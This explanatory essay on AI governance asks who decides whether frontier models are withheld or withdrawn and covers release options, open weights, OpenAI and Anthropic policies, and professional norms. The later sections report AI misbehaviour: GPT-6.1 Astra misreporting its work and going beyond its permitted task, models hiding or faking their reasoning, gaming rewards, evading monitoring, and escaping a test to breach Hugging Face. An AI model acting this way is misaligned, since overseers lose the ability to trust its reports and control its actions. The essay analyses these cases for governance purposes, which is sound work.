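# Who decides whether a frontier AI model is withheld or withdrawn

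## What is being decided when a frontier model is withheld or withdrawn?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models then available. "General-purpose" means that one model can draft a contract, debug a program and summarise a medical paper, whereas older AI systems each did one job. A few companies build frontier models, and each time one finishes a new model, it has to decide who may use it and on what terms. Many of these decisions cause little argument. But when tests show that a model can find security flaws in the software that hospitals and banks run on, or that its safeguards fail more often than anyone hoped, people who have read the same results may disagree about whether the public should have it, and someone has to make the final decision. A decision to release, withhold, restrict or withdraw a model is a contested call if informed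 people disagree about it.

At the end of training, the developer holds a very large file of numbers, the model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of producing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the file costs little, so the effect of withholding or withdrawing a model depends heavily on where the copies are.

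Under hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls. Users send requests over the internet through a chat application or an API, which lets other programs call the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines. People often call such models "open source", but this is usually wrong because the developer usually doesn't release the training data or training code.

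### The range of decisions

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable weights, and fully open, where the developer also publishes the data and code. More open releases let outsiders study a model better but give its developer less control over it. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides each release decision into three parts: which parts of the model to share, what people may do with them, and who gets access. A developer can therefore give government testers much deeper access than it gives the public.

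Solaiman's gradient describes launches. The table adds the ways back.

| Decision | What people outside the company get | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model internal (withhold) | Nothing | Yes, by releasing it later |
| Release it to selected users (restrict) | Hosted access for chosen organisations | Yes, by widening the list or revoking access |
| Release it with some abilities blocked (restrict) | Hosted access for anyone, with refusals and filters on some subjects | Yes, by changing the filters |
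| Release it generally | Hosted access to the model's full range of uses | Yes, by suspending or restricting it |
| Publish the weights | A copy of the model | No |
| Suspend it (withdraw) | Nothing for the time being | Yes, by restoring access |
| Retire it (withdraw) | Nothing, with no return planned | Yes, while the developer keeps the weights and will pay to run them |

A withheld model can still cause harm. Helen Toner, head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, pointed out in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that insiders can misuse an unreleased model and it can leak to adversaries.

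Selected access can be a step toward general release or as far as the release goes. CNBC noted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that Anthropic gave its Mythos model to only a handful of partners. Developers can also release a model in stages. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from smallest to largest, while it and outside partners studied possible harms.

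Developers block an ability by training the model to refuse certain requests and adding filters that screen its inputs and outputs. The ability usually still remains in the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attacks on these safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still at a fairly high rate.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

Suppose a developer learns, a week after release, that its model gives real help to someone designing a pathogen. If the model is hosted, the developer can tighten a filter or shut the service down, and the change reaches every user at once. If the developer has published the weights, it can ask Hugging Face and GitHub, two large sites for sharing models and code, to delete their copies. That will stop many casual users, but a determined one can use a copy that somebody saved or uploaded elsewhere. The developer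 can also publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone switch to it.

Releasing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples, and a modest amount of fine-tuning can stop it from refusing harmful requests. One person can do this and share the altered copy with everyone else. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developer can no longer choose who gets access, monitor how they use the model, or roll the release back. The paper calls open-weight release one-directional, since a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back. Z.AI, one of the paper's co-author organisations, releases open models itself, so this criticism does not come only from developers of closed models.

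The largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power to run and modify, so, as Tse and colleagues observe, the misuse risk at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Before the irreversible step of releasing the weights, a developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less to unlock, and test the model by attacking it. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models this way before publishing them in August 2025, and reported that even versions it had deliberately fine-tuned for harm stayed below its threshold for high capability. How well such precautions hold against real attackers remains uncertain.

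A hosted model is easier to withdraw than one whose weights are public, but withdrawing it does not undo all its effects. Users still have the code they wrote with the model, and attackers still know about the security flaws it helped them find. A competitor may also have trained its own model on the hosted model's answers, a technique called distillation. Weights can also become public without anyone deciding to publish them. Stability AI planned to host its image generator, Stable Diffusion, for a while before releasing the weights, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted launch. As of December 2025, no theft of a closed model's weights had been publicly confirmed, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

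### Two ways to be wrong

A wrongful release means releasing, or failing to withdraw, a model whose harm outweighs its benefit. A wrongful restriction occurs when a developer or a government withholds, restricts or withdraws a model whose benefit outweighs its harm.

The relevant harm is what a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models, search engines and textbooks. Specialists call this marginal risk. Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Open vs. Closed* that benefits should be measured the same way. A weakness of this method is that ten releases may each add a small, tolerable risk to the one before, but together add up to a risk nobody would have accepted in a single step.

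Wrongly restricting a hosted model is often the milder error because the developer can reverse the decision a month later, but it cannot recover the lost time. Kembery and colleagues describe three kinds of harm from restriction. People lose useful applications, such as a version tuned for a language that no large company serves. Power over the technology becomes concentrated in the few organisations that have access. Safety researchers, who need deep access to models, fall behind while the models may still be safe to study. An open-weight release also has benefits that hosted access cannot fully match. A hospital can run the model without sending patient records to anyone, and outside researchers can check the developer's claims for themselves.

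Withholding a model usually only delays the arrival of its abilities. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. The delay can still be very valuable if defenders use it to fix weaknesses.

There is no good count of how often either mistake has happened. In July 2024 Bateman and colleagues, a group that included people from AI companies, universities and civil society, found no compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model that it clearly should not have. They called this judgment tentative at best, because nobody knew how to measure a model's overall effect. It is now more than two years and several generations of models old. Özcan and colleagues answer that an absence of catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. Wrongful restrictions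 are hard to count because, unlike the victims of a cyberattack, the people who would have gained from a withheld model mostly never find out.

### One set of test results, opposite decisions

Better testing does not settle these disputes by itself, as an invented case shows. A company has built a model that is very good at finding flaws in hospital software. Its testers tried 200 times to get past the safeguards and succeeded 6 times. With the safeguards bypassed, the model broke into a simulated hospital network in 3 runs out of 10. Together, these rates imply about one successful break-in per 110 attempts. Everyone accepts these figures and agrees that a year of general release would be worth $50 million, mostly to software firms that could repair their products sooner.

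Anna would release the model. She thinks the company would spot and ban anyone who kept trying, and that real hospitals have defenders, which the simulation lacked. She estimates a 1 in 100 chance of a serious attack that would not otherwise have happened, and puts the cost of such an attack at $2 billion. The expected harm is therefore $20 million, well under the benefit.

Ben thinks attackers will open new accounts and trade the tricks that work. He puts the chance at 1 in 10 and the expected harm at $200 million, and he thinks the model should stay inside the company. Carla accepts Anna's estimate of 1 in 100. But she knows that many hospitals share the same few suppliers and expects one attack to spread through all of them. She puts the cost of that attack at $20 billion, so her expected harm is also $200 million.

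David does not dispute Anna's numbers, but he still says no. The $50 million goes to software firms and the developer, while the losses would fall on patients who never used the model and whom nobody has consulted or promised to compensate. He does not think a net benefit entitles one group to risk another's safety.

Testing the safeguards with more attacks might persuade Ben. Carla needs a study of hospital suppliers rather than a test of the model. No experiment will persuade David, but a compensation fund or a rule making the developer pay might. All four might agree to give the model to the software firms first, which is one reason restricted release is so attractive in practice.

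Real disputes mix all of these disagreements, and the parties often do not notice which one they are having. Bateman and colleagues point out that release decisions rest on imperfect information, so they reflect the decision-maker's tolerance for risk, which is a value judgment. An institution that settles contested decisions needs some standing to make such judgments as well as the skill to read test results.

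### Five criteria for comparing institutions

Institutions ranging from a company's own leadership to a government ministry could settle a dispute over whether to withhold or withdraw a model. They can be compared on their relevant knowledge, financial independence from the model's release, accountability, speed, and power to enforce decisions.

The developer has the advantage in knowledge of the model itself, but other knowledge is also relevant. Solaiman notes that judging a system's effects on the world takes expertise from several disciplines, which one organisation rarely has. In the invented case, the person who understood hospital suppliers knew the most important fact but had no special knowledge of AI.

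It matters whether the decision-maker profits from release, because a developer earns money from a model only by letting people use it. Kembery and colleagues add that responsible decisions about access may conflict with a company's duties to its shareholders. A decision-maker that doesn't profit from release may still be unfair, since a rival gains when a competitor's model stays off the market, and a government has interests of its own.

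Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to someone who can both question it and impose consequences. A company that publishes hundreds of pages of test results is transparent, but it is not accountable if no reader can demand a further answer or penalise a bad one. An official who can be sacked but never has to give reasons is not accountable either. Bateman and colleagues ask that anyone who makes release decisions at least be consistent, be open about their reasons, and consciously weigh interests beyond the company's own.

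When a hosted model turns out to be dangerous, every hour of delay matters, but rushing the checks before a release is also dangerous. Toner told Axios that any test or approval required before launch will face heavy commercial pressure to finish quickly. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least weeks, and sometimes years.

Many otherwise sensible arrangements lack the power to enforce their decisions. A company can switch off only its own model, and Özcan and colleagues point out that one developer may freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to open. Licence terms offer weak protection. Meta's licences forbade military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. Governments can compel companies within their reach but not the holders of copies abroad, which is why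 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest.

No institution is likely to do well in every respect. The people who know a model best usually work for the company that sells it, and a body that must hear objections and give reasons will be slower than one that doesn't have to.

### Who decides in late 2026

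Developers still make the initial decision, but the US government has intervened since June 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) attributes the delay to the company's own wish for stronger safeguards. The government's role grew out of an order that President Trump issued in June, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as setting up voluntary scrutiny of frontier models before release. The same month, export controls led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline. By July, two people familiar with the matter had told CNBC that the administration dictated which organisations could use the newest models, while a White House official denied that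 it approved releases. According to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished its framework for frontier models in early August without publishing it, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found it still unpublished in mid-October. Six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September and are to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to the timetable in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Congress has considered bills that would require evaluation before release and create ways to suspend dangerous systems, but Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reported in November that none had become law.

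## How do developers decide to hold a model back?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a policy on how they handle dangerous models and who inside the company decides. Both policies began with capability thresholds. For each threshold, the company describes a dangerous capability that a future model might have, tests new models for it, and promises certain safeguards once a model has it. The companies wrote these rules for themselves and can change them. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting its own by August.

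### From a test result to a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers a model's ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, attack computer systems, and speed up AI research. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, it also promises safeguards during development, because a model that good at hacking could do harm before release.

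OpenAI's documents set different thresholds for harm. The Preparedness Framework defines harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. On cost alone, Anna's $2 billion hospital attack and Carla's $20 billion attack in the invented case would both count under the second document but not the first.

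Staff begin with quick tests that measure stand-ins for the dangerous ability. Some of these tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. OpenAI treats one round of results as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, since people may later get more out of the same model with better tools. It then adds slower evidence, such as attacks by human experts and tests by outsiders, and reaches what it calls a "holistic judgment". OpenAI reports that it has treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

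The evidence goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, which recommends what safeguards the model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The framework's appendix on decision-making defines "leadership" as the chief executive or someone the chief executive has chosen. That person makes the final decision on release, so the advisory group can warn against a release but cannot block it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says that determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, which leaves it unclear whether the group has to see every case.

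The board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, sits above the executives. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described the committee as overseeing major model releases. It is also responsible for approving the criteria a model must meet before launch. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on the committee until September 2024, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The board can reverse the leadership's decisions.

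The committee's strongest power comes from a deal with state officials. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and when it restructured its commercial arm in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. Its memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general records that the committee can require further safeguards, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Someone outside the company therefore has a written record of the commitment. Soon after the deal, Kolter told the Associated Press that he could not say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. By the definition of accountability used here, the committee can impose consequences on OpenAI's executives, but the public cannot question the committee.

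### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, issued in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its ability to build them outran its ability to make them safe. The second version was less absolute. It committed the company to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed the next level of safeguards and the company could not put them in place immediately.

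Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, but the break with earlier editions came in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February. Anthropic replaced the pledge in those editions with two kinds of document. It sets out its goals for safety work in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and it explains in regular Risk Reports what dangers its models pose and why it has decided to continue. It also separated the measures it recommends for the whole industry from those it will take alone. According to *Time*, Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it believes both that it is leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

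Suppose Anthropic's tests show a danger that it cannot yet contain, and a rival is one month behind. The 2023 pledge would have required Anthropic to stop, but the 2026 policy allows it to decide that one month is not a significant lead and carry on. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, says one purpose of the Risk Reports is to let Anthropic signal publicly that industry-wide risk is unacceptable, even if it proceeds.

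Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the change to *Time* by arguing that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training while its competitors raced ahead. The argument has some merit, because if a rival releases an equally dangerous model a month later, a pause delays the danger by only a month and may give the lead to a less careful company. But if every developer in a close race reasons this way, none of them will ever stop. Companies also have the least time to check their work when the race is close, and Anthropic itself judges how large its lead is.

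It is unclear how much the old pledge was worth, because nobody outside Anthropic could enforce it and the company removed it before anyone had seen it bind in a hard case. Anthropic has still shown some restraint since dropping it, choosing on its own to delay training in November. But outsiders can no longer compare the company's conduct with a rule it set in advance, so they have to judge its reasons case by case.

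Under the second version of the policy, the final decision belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The Trust is a separate body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors and whose members hold no shares in the company. Kaplan took over as Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, which meant that one of Anthropic's founders was checking its decisions.

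GovAI finds that under version 3 the board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, for instance because similar models are already available. This check is sensible because a company in a hurry may be tempted to justify a release by pointing to what its rivals have already done. An outside party must review a report only if the model is "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar, and Anthropic also considers the report significantly redacted. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews itself and to approve the reviewers. Otherwise, the Trust influences releases mostly indirectly, through the directors it appoints.

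### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access only to selected organisations that would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software.

The evidence was mostly about hacking. In one test, Anthropic's security researchers had models try to write working attacks for flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had since repaired. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The researchers also reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security.

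Anthropic said it held the model back because attackers could use these skills as easily as defenders, so defenders should have time to repair their software first. It also wrote in the system card, the safety report that developers publish with a new model, that the decision did not stem from any requirement in its Responsible Scaling Policy. By Anthropic's own reading, then, the policy would have let it sell the model to everyone, but its managers decided not to. That speaks well of their judgment in this case, but different managers could have followed the same policy and released the model.

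Outsiders could check an unusual amount of this. Maintainers of the affected software could confirm the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. For unfixed flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a document. Once it is safe to publish the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had written the document by April. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview separately. The model was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

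These checks support the claim that the model was very good at hacking, but they can't show that withholding it was right. Judging that requires an estimate of how many attackers would have got past the safeguards in a general release, and how many smaller organisations would have used the model to fix their own software. Anthropic made that estimate itself. Its motives are also hard for outsiders to judge, because a company that announces a model too dangerous to sell is advertising how capable its models are.

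### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the task it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

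Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the trade-off behind the problem. Users dislike an agent that gives up before the work is done, which OpenAI calls "model laziness", and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on this. But if a user asks an agent to repair a program that turns out to need a password nobody gave it, a persistent agent may look for the password instead of stopping, and the user may not find out. Jain told the *Journal* that the right balance was hard to find. OpenAI planned to investigate why the model had got worse and to keep refining it, so this was closer to a delay than a cancellation, and Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* reports it as a delay.

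Neither fault is among the three abilities that the Preparedness Framework tracks. The Frontier Governance Framework includes tiers for loss of control, which cover deception and unauthorised action, but OpenAI describes most of that scheme as exploratory. The company seems to have relied on a general standard of good behaviour that it had not published as a threshold. As with Mythos Preview, people who had seen the test results used their judgment to make the decision, rather than the best-known part of the policy.

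Outsiders could check much less about GPT-6.1 Astra than about Mythos Preview. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out that the report did not name them. Without the names or scores, readers can't tell whether the model was slightly worse or alarming. The press accounts quote Jain and mention concerns among OpenAI's researchers, but they don't establish who made the final decision or whether the board's committee was involved.

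OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's summary that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. So OpenAI released a model that still had some weakness in honest reporting, which was one of its reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model may have been much better than the shelved one, but the summary compares it with GPT-6 Astra. Without the missing scores, readers cannot tell from that comparison how much OpenAI had fixed or whether it had lowered its standard.

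### A safety board that a partner went around

Before either of these decisions, OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review powerful new models before the public could use them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without the board's approval, using an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The board found out after reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and it did nothing to stop a wider release.

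Microsoft at first disputed this and said that the tests had not used any OpenAI model, but later confirmed that they had involved an early version of GPT-4. The tests seem to have done no great harm, and GPT-4 was far weaker than the models of 2026. The case matters because the committee failed so easily. Microsoft had the model and the servers, so it could start the test without asking anyone, and it faced no visible consequences afterwards. The committee was supposed to review releases but had no way to detect one. The public learned about the test more than a year later, because someone who had left the company spoke about it.

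### Employees who doubt that some models can ever be released

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who say that many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some of these employees think researchers will solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

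Their worry is partly technical. Developers improve models by rewarding them for passing tests, and a more capable model is better at finding ways to collect the reward without doing the work properly, including by getting around safety measures. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but Mills' sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version of it. If they are right, the evidence that reaches a safety committee is getting worse just as the decisions become harder. OpenAI's own results, as thezvi quotes them, suggest the same. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning.

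Mills' sources are anonymous and some of them work outside the companies, so readers cannot tell how many employees "many" refers to. The article is better evidence of a serious dispute than of which side is right. Some of the researchers and employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

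One proposal is for developers to keep their best models internal and sell only products built on them. But Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In July 2026, OpenAI models that Mills says were unreleased escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. A developer that withholds a model still has to decide whether its own staff should use it, and outsiders see even less of that decision than they do of a release. Employees who object have little formal say in it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders, and the chief executive makes the final decision.

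### Should the company have the last word?

The developer's main advantage is finding out about problems first. Nobody outside OpenAI could have known in September that GPT-6.1 Astra reported its work less honestly than the model before it. An outside body could learn this only if the company shared its results or let the body's testers in, as both companies have now promised to do. The developer can also act at once, without a hearing or a legal order. When one of its agents got through a gap in its network restrictions in September, OpenAI stopped the affected training run and, as Digital Trends reports, paused other tool-using work on its most capable models while it investigated.

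But finding out first doesn't help with a question like Carla's about hospital suppliers. The Frontier Governance Framework allows but does not require OpenAI to consult outside experts in such cases.

The effect of commercial pressure on these decisions is hard to measure. Anthropic is now a listed company. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.2 Astra as beating a Claude model on one benchmark at about 5% of the cost per task, and cut its prices by 20%, according to IBTimes UK. In such a competitive market, a month's delay loses customers. Both companies have nevertheless accepted such losses. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its annual developer conference, a very bad time to have no new model to show. Commercial pressure therefore does not decide every case. It is more likely to matter in close cases, where a "holistic judgment" could reasonably go either way and one choice would earn the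 company more money.

The problem with self-set thresholds is clearer, because OpenAI's rules have been tested in practice. In April 2025 the company wrote that if a model reached Critical in cybersecurity, it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might be such a model. The same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting those rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached Critical, and the company began releasing it that month.

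None of this necessarily broke OpenAI's rule. The 2025 version allows development to resume once the safeguards exist, and the new ones were substantial enough that Constantin puts the computing overhead of the added monitoring at about 20%. It may also be right to revise a rule when the situation it was written for arrives, because people understand the danger better by then. But OpenAI decided what a Critical safeguard was, whether it had built one, and how the rule should read from then on, all within a few weeks and with a finished product waiting. Even if all those decisions were correct, an outsider would have had to take the company's word for it.

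The public record is also lopsided. Companies announce when they hold a model back, and have good reason to, since it makes them look responsible. They would not announce that the chief executive had overruled an advisory group's recommendation to delay a release. Two well-publicised acts of restraint in 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how often companies overrule their own safety staff.

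## Can professional norms settle contested release decisions?

A professional norm is a rule of conduct that members of an occupation hold one another to without a statute. Newcomers learn such rules in training, often before they have a career to protect. Colleagues judge one another's work, and those judgments affect later hiring. Members disclose what others need to know, such as who paid for a study. Someone who seriously breaks the rules may never publish or find work again, and a doctor or lawyer can lose the right to practise. That last penalty usually depends on a licensing statute, so even professions known for policing themselves rely on the state for their strongest sanction.

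A professional norm could help with contested releases because it would apply to people rather than companies. An engineer at OpenAI who thought a launch was reckless could point to a rule that her counterparts at Google and Anthropic also accepted and that her chief executive couldn't quickly rewrite.

Machine learning has only some of the institutions that support professional norms. *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, a 2021 white paper from the Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings companies and outside groups together, describes peer review as a form of self-regulation. In peer review, independent experts assess a paper before a conference or journal accepts it. But researchers also publish through preprint archives, blog posts and open-source code, which don't require a reviewer's approval. Disclosure rules are recent. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference,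 first required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. The Partnership on AI also notes that researchers are rarely trained in risk assessment.

The weakest part of professional norms is excluding people who break them. Nobody needs a licence to train or release a model, and a researcher whom one company considers reckless can work for another. The Partnership describes a talented young researcher who avoids employers that review risky work, because publishing everything is better for her career.

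### GPT-2 and the attempt to start a norm

In 2019 machine-learning researchers expected one another to share their advances so that others could check and build on them. OpenAI broke with this norm in February, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could turn two sentences about unicorns in the Andes into a coherent nine-paragraph news article. OpenAI published only a small, 117-million-parameter version because it worried that people would use the full 1.5-billion-parameter model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse and spam.

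Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, recorded that some observers approved of the caution, while others accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention or suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". In May OpenAI published a version with 345 million parameters and offered the two larger versions to selected partners who were working on defences against misuse. It published the smaller of these in August and the full model in November.

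OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then. With only one release to go on, we can't tell whether this was because the model was never dangerous enough to hold back or because the delay gave people time to prepare.

The effect on other developers is easier to see. Hugging Face limited the release of a chatbot and explained how people could misuse it. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the largest version of GROVER, a similar model, partly because of OpenAI's argument. AI21 Labs, a start-up, published a text generator with 345 million parameters, arguing that models of that size were already public. This reasoning can weaken such a norm, because each release makes the next model of the same size seem harmless.

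Connor Leahy, whom Crootof calls a "curious hacker", independently rebuilt the full 1.5-billion-parameter model. He planned to publish it but decided not to, to help establish a norm of careful release. No one could have punished him for publishing, so his decision is good evidence that someone can follow a norm out of conscience alone. But two recent Brown University graduates also built a full-size copy and published it in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

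### What a publication norm would ask

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, thought OpenAI had started a useful conversation whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous. She argued that researchers should agree on principles before the next hard case. Markets and politics favour immediate, concrete benefits over distant risks spread across many people, and a researcher who decides alone may follow self-interest without noticing.

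Besides the size and likelihood of a harm, she considers whether it could be reversed, whether there would be time to prepare for it, and what the world would lose if the work stayed secret. She also asks whether injured people would learn what had happened to them, could trace it to its source and would get compensation. David, in the invented hospital case, objected on those grounds, and a calculation of net benefit would have missed his objection.

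A developer may also use safety as a pretext for keeping a profitable secret. Crootof responds that a developer can withhold a system and still disclose what it can do and why it is being withheld. Other researchers can then judge the reasons and publicly criticise bad ones, which refines the norm for later decisions. By this test, Anthropic did fairly well with Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI did poorly with GPT-6.1 Astra.

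Crootof also sees a danger in too much caution. Nobody can recall published weights, so waiting may always seem the right choice, and a strict rule of waiting would block a great deal of useful research. She leaves open who should weigh these risks, and suggests that different harms may need different bodies.

The list helps people notice what they have overlooked, but it can't settle a disagreement like the one between Anna and Ben. Both would consider the likelihood of an attack, as Crootof asks, and still estimate it very differently.

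The Partnership on AI turned similar ideas into six recommendations in 2021:

- Researchers should report in their papers what the work contributes and is for, what consequences it might have, and how much computing power it took.
- They should make discussion of those consequences a normal part of research.
- Research leaders should review possible harms early, when changing a project is still cheap.
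- They should commend people who point out harms, instead of letting them suffer for it.
- Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers check whether authors have thought seriously about consequences.
- They should set up a separate process to decide whether a paper is too dangerous to publish.

It makes sense that the last two separate peer review from the process for withholding work, because a peer reviewer can tell whether an author has engaged with the risks without deciding whether the paper should be published. Only the separate process could withhold anything.

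All six concern research, and most take effect around the publication of a paper. A company doesn't need a conference's acceptance to launch a model in a chat application. The Partnership recognized this gap and listed common protocols for product releases among the remaining work. Since then, the most contested decisions have shifted to product releases.

### Why computer security has a working norm

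Computer security shows that a norm of temporary secrecy can last. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the company or volunteers who maintain it before telling the public, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Attackers learn of the flaw later, and users get a repair sooner. Many finders also set a deadline after which they will publish the flaw anyway, so the maintainer can't keep it secret indefinitely.

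The norm serves nearly everyone involved. The finder still gets the credit, the maintainer avoids a crisis, and the secrecy ends when the repair is ready. It also helps that there is normally one obvious party to notify. The Partnership on AI points out that in AI there often isn't one. If a researcher invents a way to make realistic fake video, the weakness is in human eyesight, which no company can repair. She could tell people who work on detecting fakes, but somebody would have to vet them, since anyone can claim to do that work.

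The norm of coordinated disclosure fits only part of the Claude Mythos Preview case. Anthropic could report the flaws the model found to maintainers who were able to repair them, but nobody could repair the model's ability to find more. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access, which let defenders go first, as coordinated disclosure does. A software embargo can end when the repair comes out, but no comparable event shows when a hacking model has become safe to sell to everyone, so somebody has to decide when to do so and may decide wrongly.

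Biologists have had mixed results using professional norms to handle a harder version of this problem. After two studies in the early 2000s that some people thought could help bioweapons development, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous content. But publication takes only one willing journal, and in 2018 one published a method for making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, over the objections of microbiologists.

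### The unilateralist's curse

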